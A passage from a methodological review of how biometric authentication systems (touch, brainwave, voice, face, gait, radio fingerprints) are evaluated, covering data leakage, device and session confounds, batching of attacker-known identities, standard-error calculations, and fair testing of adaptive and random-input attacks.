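Brainwave systems show a similar gap. Chaurasia and colleagues used two data sets with repeated sessions. On the larger one, with 54 people, the best of seven methods had an EER of 1.39% within a session. The lowest EER rose to 11.99% when they enrolled people in one session and tested them in another a week or more later. On the smaller data set, it rose from 3.16% to 24.80%.

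This gap arises partly because the within-session figure benefits from cues that vanish when the person takes the headset off, and partly because people's signals change over time. Testing at several intervals helps to separate these effects. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, used 6,007 sessions from 345 people and found an EER of 6.7% after one day and 14.3% after a year. Both figures come from comparing different sessions, so the increase probably reflects change over time. Fallahi and colleagues recommend updating the stored samples after successful logins, which could reduce this increase.

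### Shared devices

Swipe data depends partly on the phone, because screens differ in size, in how often they record the finger's position and in how they measure pressure. Georgiev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the iPhone model from a single swipe, and tested it on people whose swipes were not in the training data. It was right 44% of the time with nine phone models, compared with 11% for guessing, and 49% of the time with three phone models that have the same screen size and resolution, compared with 33% for guessing.

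Someone who picks up a victim's phone uses the same device as the victim. But in a data set of mixed phones, most impostors use a different model, so the classifier can reject many of them by recognising the phone. To measure this effect, Georgiev and colleagues compared users of each iPhone model with equally large groups drawn from all models. For the iPhone 7, the equal error rate was 11.8% when everyone had the same model and 8.7% when the models were mixed. Their detailed results show a difference of 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points across the nine models, although their summary gives 3.2 to 5.8. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine models.

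Mixed devices are acceptable if the claim is about remote attackers, who can send data from any phone. Whether the device counts as a leak or as legitimate evidence therefore depends on the threat model.

A change of device can also make a result hard to interpret without inflating it. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) tested typing with a sensor glove on ten people, one of whom was the genuine user. The system learned that user's typing from a desktop session and was tested on a laptop session from another day. Each of the other nine people was left out of training once and used as the impostor in that test. Only one impostor had typed on a laptop, so eight of the nine tests compared a genuine user on a laptop with an impostor on a desktop. In those eight, the training data also included the laptop impostor, labelled "reject".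 A classifier that responded to the device might therefore reject the genuine user. The study acknowledges the problem, but these eight tests cannot separate the effect of the person from that of the keyboard.

To measure the combined effect of these choices, Georgiev and colleagues ran two complete evaluations, each with 40 users and repeated 100 times. The lenient one mixed phone models, included the attackers in training and chose training swipes at random. Its EER was 4.9%. The strict one used only the iPhone 7, excluded the attackers from training and did not split any session between training and testing. Its EER was 13.8%, almost three times as high.

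Strict controls quickly reduce the available data. Of the 470 remote users, 73 had an iPhone 7. If the evaluation is limited to that group, then for each legitimate user, holding out half of the other 72 users as attackers leaves 36 for training. An evaluator who plans to control for the device would do better to recruit people with the same phone model from the start.

Georgiev and colleagues also warn that averaging scores over several swipes makes results hard to compare, even though it doesn't leak data. Averaging the scores of two consecutive swipes reduced their EER from 8.2% to 5.9%, and averaging 12 reduced it to below 3%. However, a system that waits for 20 swipes would give an intruder about 14 seconds on the phone before it made a decision.

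### Does leakage change which method wins?

Evidence from brainwave authentication suggests that leakage can make published rankings misleading, because it inflates some systems' apparent performance more than others'. Chaurasia and colleagues tested seven methods on nine data sets, with known attackers (people whose data the classifier was trained on) and unknown ones. They report the increase in EER from known to unknown attackers as a relative change, so "384%" means that the error became nearly five times as large. The table combines these percentages with the average of their published EERs for unknown attackers. Dividing that average by one plus the relative increase gives the EER for known attackers.

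| Method | EER, known attackers | EER, unknown attackers | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7% | 3.6% | 384% |
| Random forest | 0.9% | 1.5% | 76% |
| Twin neural network | 1.3% | 2.3% | 76% |
| SVM | 1.4% | 2.3% | 67% |
| LDA | 1.5% | 5.5% | 276% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 3.5% | 5.6% | 58% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.7% | 11.3% | 6% |

Logistic regression ranks first against known attackers but fourth against unknown ones. A researcher who used the leaky test to choose a method would have picked one with more than twice the random forest's error against unknown attackers.

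The overall average given earlier for unknown attackers, 4.6%, is 60% higher than the 2.87% for known attackers. Measured from the higher average, the same gap is a 38% reduction. Chaurasia and colleagues give both figures, but the summary of their paper applies the 38% reduction to unknown attackers, which makes the harder test sound like the easier one.

The ranking of the methods changed again when they were tested on a new session. On the data set of 54 people, the twin neural network, which learns an embedding, had the lowest EER of the seven methods within a session. Across sessions, it ranked fifth, with an EER of 20.68%, and the SVM ranked first. Chaurasia and colleagues suggest that the network had too little data to learn which features persist from one session to the next.

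Other studies found more even effects. In the typing experiment, the SVM and the neural network lost almost the same proportion, and the network stayed ahead. In FETA, attacker data lowered the EER by 2.55 points for the SVM and 3.96 for k-nearest neighbours, which accepts or rejects a swipe according to the most similar swipes in training. Georgiev and colleagues argue that k-nearest neighbours gains more because it relies heavily on individual examples, but it has one of the smallest relative increases in the brainwave table. The type of classifier therefore seems a poor guide to how much a leaky result should be corrected, and rerunning the test with a proper split is safer.

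Not every study finds that unknown attackers make performance worse. Chaurasia and colleagues mention an earlier brainwave experiment in which performance against them was slightly better. Other studies found increases in the EER ranging from 10% to a factor of 17.5. Differences in the number of people, the signals and the classifiers could all contribute to this range.

### When the defender really does know the outsiders

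Training on the test impostors is a mistake only if the defender wouldn't have their data in practice. Suppose twelve nurses share a ward computer and the hospital wants to stop them from logging in as one another. All twelve have enrolled, so the hospital can legitimately train each nurse's classifier to reject the other eleven. A test with unknown attackers would measure protection against a different threat, and would probably understate the protection the nurses have from one another. Ayotte and colleagues accept that training on every impostor is valid when the defender knows them all, though they consider such cases rare.

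When the people in the test also appear in the training data, the security claim should cover only those people. A finding that a nurse on this ward gets into a colleague's account in 1% of attempts does not show how often a visitor or a nurse who joins next month would succeed. If visitors can reach the computer, the hospital needs a second false acceptance rate, measured on people absent from training. The two rates should stay separate, because an average would depend on how many people from each group the evaluator happened to test.

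Even when the outsiders are known, shared sessions and devices can inflate measured accuracy, so the nurses' test samples should come from later sessions than their training samples and from the computer they would use in practice. The result also applies only to zero-effort attempts, not to a nurse who practises imitating a colleague's typing.

Identity leakage changed results by only 0.3 points in FETA's largest groups, so it may matter little in a data set with hundreds of people, but few studies in FETA's review came close to that size.

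### Whether practice has improved

The problem extends beyond authentication. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* and found that 73% used at least some training data that would not be available in practice. All 30 papers had at least three of the ten faults they looked for.

There seems to be no count for touchscreens more recent than FETA's, and recent work on other signals is mixed. Thiebaud and colleagues cite a review of heart-signal studies in which only five of 32 results came from authentication tests across sessions. Their own study separates both patients and sessions. *PromptPrint* also splits by person and uses an automated check to confirm that no one is both an enrolled user and an impostor.

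Other studies still train and test within the same session. *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (2026) trains on the first two-thirds of each session and tests on the last third for three of its four data sets, following earlier studies. This makes its results comparable with theirs but preserves the session leak. In their main experiments, Tapal and Bagley enrol and attack people within one session, which they describe as standard practice for brainwaves and known to overstate accuracy. In a supplementary test, they enrolled people in their first session and attacked the system with each later session separately. Recordings of people at rest remained easy to forge, so the session leak had not created that weakness.

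*SoK*, the 2025 review of Wi-Fi biometrics, criticises the field for applying person-independent splits inconsistently and describes its own split as in line with that principle, but its experiment tests the system on the same people it was trained on. Each person holds a hand above an antenna for a two-minute recording that yields five samples, four for training and the fifth for testing. The best EER, 0.14%, therefore describes how well the system tells apart people it was trained on, using samples from the same recordings.

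## Fixed victims and repeated batches of attacker-known identities

An attack that learns from other people's data can vary in strength depending on who those people are. Mor and colleagues used a single set of people, so they could not measure this variation. An evaluator can measure it by building the attack several times, each time from different people's data, and running every version against the same victims.

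The effect can be large. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a voice-recognition model and ties it to particular speakers in the training data. The attacker tries to log in as an enrolled person whose voice resembles one of those speakers. With 20 training speakers fixed in advance, each paired with the most similar enrolled person, the attack mostly succeeded less than 20% of the time. With the 20 most similar pairs in the whole data set, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against several victims. But choosing the most similar pairs changed both the victims and the training speakers, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

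### The procedure

The evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the victims and enrol them. Set aside the samples that will test their genuine logins, and any samples that the threat model lets the attacker have.
2. Train the authenticator, choose its threshold on the validation identities, and freeze both.
3. Shuffle the remaining identities and divide them into batches. Each batch has as many people as the claim allows the attacker to know.
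4. Take one batch and one random seed, and build the attack from scratch.
5. Run the attack against every victim, with the same number of tries for each, and record the share of attempts that the authenticator accepts.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with other seeds, and then with every other batch.

Garcia and colleagues exclude one victim from the users the attacker knows. Here all the victims are excluded, so no batch can include any of them.

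Because the authenticator and its threshold stay the same, differences between batches can only come from the attack. The result applies to one trained authenticator. If the claim is about a method of building authenticators, the evaluator also has to retrain the authenticator with several seeds and run the batches against each version.

The attack should be rebuilt from scratch for each batch, because a network that is trained on the first batch and then on the second draws on twice as many people. A similar problem arises if every version of the attack starts from the same public network, such as a face model trained on thousands of people. Those people are also part of what the attacker knows, and a new batch changes only the rest of that knowledge. The security claim should therefore name the public network.

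The evaluator should keep the success rate for every victim and every batch, as well as the averages. An invented example with four victims and three batches illustrates why.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim A | 60% | 52% | 62% | 58% |
| Victim B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 38% |
| Victim C | 22% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Victim D | 10% | 46% | 10% | 22% |
| Average | 33% | 36% | 33% | 34% |

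The attack built from batch 2 is the weakest against A, B and C, but more than four times as successful as the others against D. Perhaps someone in batch 2 resembles D. The batch averages in the bottom row differ little, so an evaluator who had kept only that row would have missed this and had no reason to look for such a person.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 30 victims and ten batches of 20 people, with no one in more than one batch, and builds the attack with three seeds for each batch. That makes 30 versions of the attack and 900 success rates, which average 40%. All the numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator treats each success rate as a sum:

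success rate = overall average + victim effect + batch effect + seed effect + remainder

The effects vary independently, with these standard deviations.

| Source | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 15 | Some people are easier to impersonate, whichever batch the attacker has |
| Batch | 4 | Some batches produce a stronger attack against everyone |
| Seed | 2 | Some training runs produce a stronger attack against everyone |
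| Remainder | 9 | Anything particular to one victim in one run, including luck |

The first step is to find how much the ten batch averages differ. Each covers the same 30 victims, so the victim effects raise or lower all ten by the same amount and contribute nothing to the differences. The other sources do contribute. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up across independent sources, and averaging over several independent values divides it by their number. A batch average contains one batch effect, three seed effects and 90 remainders, so its variance is

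4² + 2²/3 + 9²/90 = 16 + 1.33 + 0.90 = 18.23

The standard deviation of the batch averages is the square root of this, or 4.27 points. With ten independent batches, the standard error of the overall average is 4.27/√10, or 1.35 points. This is the uncertainty in the test's estimate of the attack's average success against these 30 victims, over all the batches an attacker might have had.

If the claim is about people in general, the evaluator must also allow for the chance that these 30 were unusually easy or hard to impersonate. The variance from this source is 15²/30, or 7.5, and the standard error becomes

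√(7.5 + 18.23/10) = √9.32 = 3.05 points

Adding batches reduces only the second term. Even with unlimited batches, the standard error for new victims would be √7.5, or 2.74 points, because the test would still include only 30 victims.

An evaluator doesn't know the four standard deviations in advance, but the table of results is enough to estimate both standard errors. For these victims, the evaluator takes the standard deviation of the ten batch averages and divides by √10. For new victims, the squared standard error is

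(SD of victim averages)²/30 + (SD of batch averages)²/10 − (remainder SD)²/900

Subtracting the last term avoids counting the remainder twice, since both of the other terms include it. In the example, this gives 7.59 + 1.82 − 0.09 = 9.32, as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 43% for these victims and from about 34% to 46% for new ones. Treating the 900 success rates as independent would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, less than half the correct figure for these victims and a fifth of the correct figure for new ones.

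The simple sum fits less well when a batch happens to suit one victim, as batch 2 suited D. All three seeds share that advantage, so averaging over them doesn't remove it. Even if the whole remainder were of this kind, the standard error for these victims would rise only from 1.35 to 1.42, and the observed spread of the batch averages already includes that increase. The sum also fits badly when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. A weaker batch may take four points away from a victim at 40%, but it can't do so for a victim at 2%.

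### Where extra runs help

The same formulas show what the evaluator would gain from a larger experiment.

| Victims | Batches | Seeds per batch | Standard error, these victims | Standard error, new victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 1.35 | 3.05 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 1.27 | 3.02 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 0.87 | 2.87 |
| 30 | 40 | 3 | 0.68 | 2.82 |
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.35 |

Using ten times as many seeds improves the result very little. Thirty batches with one seed each take no more computing than ten batches with three each, and they reduce the standard error for these victims by about a third. However, they need 600 attacker-known identities instead of 200, and with only one seed per batch the evaluator can't tell a strong batch from a lucky training run. For a claim about new victims, doubling the number of victims helps more than quadrupling the number of batches.

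The worst choice is to run many seeds on a single batch. One batch typically differs from the average over batches by about 4 points, and nothing in the results would reveal this. With 30 seeds, the standard error calculated from the spread between runs would be only 0.47 points.

### These victims or all victims

Before collecting data, the evaluator has to decide which victims and which attackers the claim is about. These choices give four possible claims, each with its own standard error in the worked example.

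| The claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These victims, and an attacker limited to these batches | 0.47 |
| These victims, and an attacker with any similar batch | 1.35 |
| New victims, and an attacker limited to these batches | 2.78 |
| New victims, and an attacker with any similar batch | 3.05 |

A claim about these victims is enough when they are the only people who will use the system, like the twelve nurses on the shared ward computer. It is also enough for testing whether a change to the attack or the defence makes a difference to a given group. A company that sells the authenticator to the public needs a claim about new victims. Some cases fall in between. If 30 of a firm's 40 employees took part, a quarter are untested, so the victims' part of the variance falls to a quarter of its size. The standard error for all 40 is then 1.92 points.

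Limiting the claim to these batches makes sense if attackers could get the data only from one public collection and the evaluator has used all of it. Otherwise, the batches represent many others that an attacker might have, and the claim should account for variation between batches.

Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, report both kinds of uncertainty for a system that recognises ships by their radio transmitters. They trained the network with five seeds and tested it at least ten days after enrolment on 33 enrolled and 31 unknown vessels. They measured the probability that a run of signals from an unknown ship looks more suspicious than one from an enrolled ship, weighting every ship equally. This probability averaged 0.956, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across seeds. Resampling the observed ships with replacement 2,000 times gave a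 95% interval of 0.913 to 0.989. An interval based on the five seeds alone would run from about 0.940 to 0.972, less than half as wide, because it leaves out the variation in which ships happened to pass the receiver.

The victims in a small test can easily be unrepresentative. Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, attacked a system that uses a phone's motion sensors to recognise 55 people by the way they walk. For one version of the system, 11 of the 55 were no easier to impersonate with any of 178 recorded walking patterns than with ordinary impostors' walks. If a fifth of all users were this resistant, a random set of 30 victims would usually contain two to ten of them. Repeating the attack on the same victims with new batches of attacker-known identities would not reveal how many resistant users the set happened to include.

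### Paired comparisons

Fixed victims have this limitation, but they make comparisons between systems much more precise. If an evaluator tests an old and a new authenticator with the same victims and the same batches, an easy victim or a strong batch raises the attack's success rate on both systems, and the shared effect cancels in the difference. With the standard deviations of the worked example and new seeds for each system, the standard error of the difference would be 0.67 points. With separate victims and batches for each system, it would be 4.32 points. A three-point improvement would be clear in the paired test but could not be distinguished from chance in the other.

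The real gain will be smaller, because the same people are not equally vulnerable under every system. When Kumar and colleagues used the accelerometer alone, the attack left 11 people unaffected. When they combined four sensors, it left 18 unaffected, but at least three of the original 11 were not among them. Such changes do not cancel out when the two systems are compared. The evaluator can measure them by subtracting one table of results from the other cell by cell, but only if both tables use the same victims and batches.

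Pairing also helps an evaluator study how the size of the attacker's data affects attack success. The evaluator can take subsets of five and ten people from each batch of 20 and compare success across the three sizes within the same batch.

### Redrawing or rotating the victims

An evaluator could instead choose new victims for every run. The table compares four designs with ten runs each, again using the invented standard deviations and three seeds per run.

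| Design | Victims in total | SD of run averages | Standard error, new victims and batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30 victims, new batch each run | 30 | 4.27 | 3.05 |
| New 30 victims each run, same batch | 300 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| New 30 victims and new batch each run | 300 | 5.07 | 1.60 |
| Same 300 victims, new batch each run | 300 | 4.17 | 1.58 |

Redrawing the victims but keeping one batch gives the least accurate estimate for attackers in general, even though its results vary least between runs. Redrawing both roughly halves the standard error compared with 30 fixed victims, because it tests 300 people. An evaluator who has 300 people to test can instead attack all of them with every batch, which is just as accurate and produces a complete table of results. When both are redrawn, a high average among the ten could mean a strong batch or an easy group of victims. The advantage of redrawing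 both is that each version of the attack has to be tried on only 30 victims, which matters if every attempt needs a person at a sensor.

Rotation is a more systematic way of changing the victims. In a ten-fold rotation of 300 people, each group of 30 serves as the victims once while the attacker learns from some or all of the others, so the average covers all 300 people. This is useful for small data sets. With 60 people, an evaluator who sets aside 30 fixed victims has only 30 left for the batches and everything else.

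But the evaluator learns little from rotation about how the attacker's data affects the results. Each victim faces only one version of the attack, so the evaluator can't tell whether someone who was easy to impersonate would have been easy for other attackers too. If the attacker learns from all nine remaining groups, any two versions of the attack share eight of them, or 89% of their data. The results will then vary much less than they would between attackers with unrelated data. A shared embedding causes a further problem. Keeping each group of victims out of its training means retraining the authenticator for every fold, so the folds also differ in their authenticator.

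### Disjoint and overlapping batches

The formulas above assume disjoint batches, meaning that no identity appears in more than one batch. Disjoint batches use up identities quickly. An evaluator with 200 attacker-known identities can make ten batches of 20, four of 50 or two of 100. A 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the average with ten batches, 3.18 with four and 12.7 with two. Precise estimates for an attacker who has 100 people's data are therefore hard to get unless the study includes many hundreds of people.

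Drawing each batch at random from the whole pool avoids this limit, because the same people can appear in many batches, but the extra batches add less information than they seem to. Suppose each person's data makes the attack stronger or weaker by some amount, and a batch's effect is the average of these amounts over its 20 members. As the evaluator draws more batches from a pool of 200 people, the average batch effect approaches the average over those 200 people, so the uncertainty from this source can't fall below 4 × √(20/200), or 1.26 points. Ten disjoint batches already reach that level, because they use everyone once.

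The error can be serious with a smaller pool. If the evaluator draws 100 batches of 20 from only 40 people, any two batches share ten members on average, which reduces the standard deviation of the batch effects from 4 points to about 2.8. Dividing by √100 gives an apparent standard error of 0.28 from this source, but the true figure is at least 2.8, ten times as large. A learned attack won't follow the averaging rule exactly, since one unusual person may help only in combination with others, but 40 people can't represent the variety among thousands under any rule. Statistical corrections for overlapping training sets widen the interval but don't make the sample more representative.

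Overlapping batches are still useful for exploring the pool. If attacks that include a particular person do consistently better, that person may be a hub. The evaluator can test this by rebuilding the attacks without that person.

### Evidence from radio transmitters

Hanna and colleagues' study of 163 WiFi transmitters provides the clearest evidence that the choice of identities matters. In one experiment, they chose 10 authorised transmitters and 63 unknown ones at random, trained the network ten times on the same data, and measured how accurately it told the two groups apart. They then repeated this with nine other random choices. Median accuracy differed by up to 9% between choices, while the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the results) within any one choice was never more than 3%.

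The two figures exaggerate the contrast because they measure spread differently. For ten values from a normal distribution, the gap between the lowest and highest is about 3.1 standard deviations on average, while the interquartile range is about 1.35. The 9% therefore suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.9 points between assignments, and the 3% suggests at most 2.2 points between trainings. The choice of transmitters probably mattered more than random variation in training, though not three times as much.

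Hanna and colleagues concluded that they should keep the ten assignments but train only once on each. By these rough figures, this would raise the standard error over assignments from 0.94 to 1.15 points and reduce the computing to a tenth. They used the same ten assignments for every method, which allows paired comparisons, but reported only each method's mean and standard deviation. Readers therefore can't tell whether one method beat another in all ten assignments or in six. For their best-performing method, results depended less on the assignment when there were more authorised transmitters, so redrawing assignments matters most in studies with few enrolled devices.

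One bad assignment can distort an average. In an earlier study with 71 of these transmitters, *Deep Learning Approaches for Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020) also used ten random assignments for each test. Accuracy generally rose with the number of authorised devices, but it dipped at 25 and 40. They traced each dip to a single assignment for which their rule had chosen a poor threshold. The network could still separate the two groups with a different threshold. The mean and standard deviation alone would have suggested that the whole method had become worse and less stable.

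A third experiment from the same group kept the authorised transmitters fixed and varied the defender's other data. In *Open Set RF Fingerprinting using Generative Outlier Augmentation*, Karunaratne, Hanna and Cabric (2021) chose ten authorised transmitters and drew sets of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 known outsiders. They then used a generative network to imitate the outsiders' signals, and tested whether adding these artificial signals to the training data helped the authenticator reject strangers. This comparison was paired, because they used the same transmitters with and without the artificial signals. When they tested another kind of generator, however, they drew new sets of outsiders, and even the results without artificial signals changed, so a difference between the two generators could come from the draw. They also appear to have drawn only one set of each size, which makes it hard to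 separate the effect of having more outsiders from that of having different ones.

In all these experiments, the researchers varied which devices were authorised, known to the defender or unknown. None of the experiments included an attacker who learned from samples, so they can't show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's data.

### How close published attacks come

No published study seems to attack a fixed set of victims with repeated random batches of attacker-known identities, though one could have gone unnoticed in a literature that covers so many kinds of signal. The nearest examples keep the victims fixed and vary another part of the attack.

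In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) built "master voices", recordings altered to match as many people as possible. They divided their speakers much as the procedure above requires: 5,205 to train the authenticator, another 1,000 for the attacker to use, a further 1,000 as victims, and another 40 to set the threshold. At a threshold meant to give a false accept rate of 1%, the master voices matched 69% of the women and 38% of the men on average.

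These averages come from 100 starting recordings for each sex, all optimised against the same attacker population. The spread in results across recordings therefore reflects the choice of starting recording but not the choice of attacker-known people. With the same number of runs, Marras and colleagues could have split the attacker's speakers of each sex into ten batches of about 50 and optimised ten starting recordings against each batch, although this would have tested an attacker with a tenth of the data.

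In another experiment, they measured success over several tries and averaged 100 repetitions, each using a random 75% of the available voices. Any two of these subsets share three-quarters of their voices on average, so under the averaging rule described above, averaging all 100 repetitions would reduce the uncertainty of a single repetition by only about 13%.

They also repeated one attack on a different speech collection, using a voice-cloning system. The attack matched 38.5% of women there, compared with 27.4% in the main collection, and 14.4% of men, compared with 8.7%. The attacker's people, the victims and the recording conditions all changed, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

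The gait study comes close in a different way, because Kumar and colleagues tried all 178 walking patterns against each of the 55 victims. They produced the patterns by recruiting nine people to walk on a treadmill with different speeds, step lengths, step widths and leg lifts. Averaged over the systems they tested, the false accept rate rose from 6% for ordinary impostors to 59% for the most successful patterns.

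Several things besides imitation could have contributed to that rise. The higher figure uses the most damaging patterns, identified after trying them all, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or predict which pattern to use. The ordinary impostors had supplied training data for each victim's classifier, but the nine imitators had not, so the classifier might have accepted the imitators more often even if they had not deliberately changed their gait. The imitators also walked on a treadmill, whereas the victims walked in a corridor.

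The 178 patterns also come from only nine people, so they are far from independent. But the experiment already produced a complete table of victims and patterns, so the results could be averaged by imitator to give nine batches of one person each. The spread of the nine averages would indicate how much the attack depends on whom the attacker recruits. Kumar and colleagues chose imitators who differed in height, weight, age and sex, so that spread might be wider than it would be among people recruited at random.

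## Whether the attack is strong enough and works on new identities

An attack's success rate can be low because the authenticator is good or because the attack is weak. Repeating the attack with new batches doesn't show which, because a weak attack built from 20 different batches gives 20 low success rates and a narrow confidence interval around them. Testing an attack on the people it was built from can cause the opposite error, making the attack look stronger than it would be against anyone else.

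### How a weak attack can look like a strong defence

The first mistake has a long history in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences. The developers of each defence had already tried to adapt their test attacks to it, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen. No single method would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated.

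A common mistake is to test a model only with attacks that follow its gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would change the score. Some defences distort the gradient and make these attacks fail, but inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching another way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a typical example of a misleading test. Tests of authenticators could have the same problem. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack would fail against it even if it accepted many forgeries.

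The brainwave study by Tapal and Bagley shows that a sophisticated attack can succeed less often than simply presenting another person's recording. They gave three attackers 1,000 rounds each. One attacker chose among eight ways of distorting a recording and used the authenticator's responses to learn which to prefer. The other two trained neural networks to produce forgeries. On one data set, in which people watched rapidly flashed characters, both networks had a success rate of 0%, while the authenticator accepted unaltered recordings of other people 11% of the time. An evaluator who had run only the networks would have missed this weakness and reported that the system blocked every attack.

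The ranking of the attacks reversed when Tapal and Bagley replaced the template authenticator with a linear support vector machine. On the flashed-image data, the networks then succeeded 19% to 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for the search over distortions. An attack that is strong against one authenticator may therefore be nearly useless against another.

### What a fair test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack designed for the new version, because rerunning the old one shows only whether the change stopped that attack.

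Researchers disagree about how much the attacker should know. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole design, because a system that withstands such an attacker also withstands less informed ones, but not vice versa. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, consider that assumption unrealistic for face recognition. They assume an ordinary user who has a few tries and sees only "accept" or "reject". Tests with either attacker are useful if the evaluator states clearly which one was assumed. An attack that exceeds the limits in a security claim doesn't refute the claim, though it may reveal a real danger.

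A comparison should also put the same effort into tuning the attack against each authenticator. Suppose a team spends weeks tuning an attack against an old authenticator until it succeeds 40% of the time, then runs it unchanged against a new one and its success rate falls to 10%. The drop may only mean that the attack's settings suit the old system. The team should tune the attack again for the new authenticator, using validation identities and the same number of tuning trials.

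Equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good attacks. In the brainwave study, the search over distortions settled on one distortion within tens of rounds, whereas at least one of the networks was still learning after 1,000. The other network could also train on enrolment data, so the three attackers had the same number of rounds but different information. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, handled this better when they compared eleven ways of searching for a face image that matches many people. They gave every method 26,400 evaluations and the same five random seeds, having found that longer runs improved the results little. Plotting success against effort would show whether an attack had stopped improving.

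A report should state each part of the attacker's budget: the data the attacker holds, the queries, the computing or money, and the tries at the victim's account. Paik and Hwang allow between 5 and 30 tries at the account, plus up to $100 of queries to a commercial face-recognition service. These queries cost the attacker money but don't trigger a lockout.

The test also needs simple baselines, such as another person's unaltered sample, a random input or an exact copy of a leaked sample. These are easy to run and sometimes work better than a complex attack. In Mor and colleagues' handwriting experiment, repeating one leaked image was more effective than the learned attack. Baselines also show how much an attack's complexity adds. Shmelkin and colleagues tested FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition network, and their main method found an image that matched 16.6% of people who were not used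 in the search. Random search, which generates many faces and keeps the best, reached 9.9%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that an evaluator who runs several attacks take the best one for each input before averaging. Suppose one attack works on half the victims and another works on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but the combined rate is 100% because every victim is vulnerable to one of them. For an authenticator, this combined rate describes an attacker who knows which attack suits the victim or has enough tries for both. The rate can also be too high because the best of many noisy results tends to include some luck, so the evaluator should measure the chosen attacks again with new tries.

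### Random inputs

The random-input attack of Zhao and colleagues is very simple and assumes that the attacker can bypass the sensor and submit data directly. They rebuilt sixteen systems, using four classifiers for each of four kinds of signal (walking, touch, face and voice). For every user, they generated a million random feature lists and measured the share that the classifier accepted at the threshold where the FAR and FRR were equal. This share estimates the volume of the acceptance region, the part of the feature space in which the classifier accepts inputs. Averaged over users, it exceeded the error rate at that threshold in nine of the sixteen systems.

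The most extreme case was a random forest for faces, which accepted 78% of random inputs despite a FAR of 3%. A support vector machine with a curved boundary, trained on the same faces, had an error rate of 4% and accepted only 1% of random inputs. This difference can't be inferred from the FAR. The impostors used to measure the FAR had also supplied training data, but this leakage couldn't plausibly explain a gap between 3% and 78%.

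A stricter threshold doesn't always block more random inputs. For the support vector machines on touch data, the share accepted hardly changed as the threshold rose. A low average can also hide a vulnerable user. The random forest for voices accepted 1% of random inputs overall but nearly all of them for one user.

Zhao and colleagues used artificial data to find out why some users are so exposed. They created 50 users with 50 features each and made one user's samples more and more variable. That user's FAR and FRR rose slightly, but the acceptance region grew until it filled almost the entire feature space. The region was also large when the other people's samples varied little, because nothing in the data then forced the classifier to draw a tight boundary. A system that compared samples with a template by cosine similarity accepted almost no random inputs, though it made more errors on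 ordinary samples.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added random noise, labelled "reject", to the training data. In the face system with the random forest, this reduced acceptance of random inputs from 78% to about zero and left the error rate at 3%. The remedy was more limited in the touch systems, which judged single swipes and already had high error rates. For these systems, they also generated random *swipes*, which the system processed as usual before classifying them.

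| Touch classifier | EER | Random features accepted, before and after noise | Random swipes accepted, before and after noise | Random swipes accepted after training on them too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 32.5% | 49% → 1% | 45% → 44% | 0% |
| Curved SVM | 26.5% | 41% → 3% | 40% → 36% | 1% |
| Random forest | 21% | 23% → 0% | 18% → 5% | 0% |
| Neural network | 32.5% | 30% → 0% | 32% → 26% | 0% |

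The noise nearly eliminated the attack it was designed for, but in three of the four systems it did little against random swipes. Once processed, those swipes fall in a tiny region of the feature space that the noise almost never reaches. Adding random swipes to the training data fixed this. But Zhao and colleagues tested the final version only against the kinds of random input it had been trained to reject, so an attacker who used a different kind might still get in.

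### Subtracting what an ordinary impostor achieves

A high attack success rate can be as misleading as a low one. Tapal and Bagley subtract the zero-effort FAR from the attack success rate at the same threshold and call the difference the attacker's lift. They compared recordings of people watching flashed images, people at rest, and people imagining hand movements, using a threshold that would reject about one genuine trial in ten.

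| Recording | Data set | Zero-effort FAR | Search over distortions | Lift (points) | Better of the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed images | Zhang | 10.3% | 13.5% | +3.2 | 2.9% |
| Flashed images | Won | 11.1% | 16.2% | +5.1 | 0.0% |
| At rest, eyes open | Wang | 81.8% | 78.4% | −3.4 | 81.3% |
| At rest, eyes closed | Wang | 81.2% | 76.0% | −5.2 | 80.6% |
| At rest, eyes open | COG-BCI | 89.6% | 85.7% | −3.9 | 88.9% |
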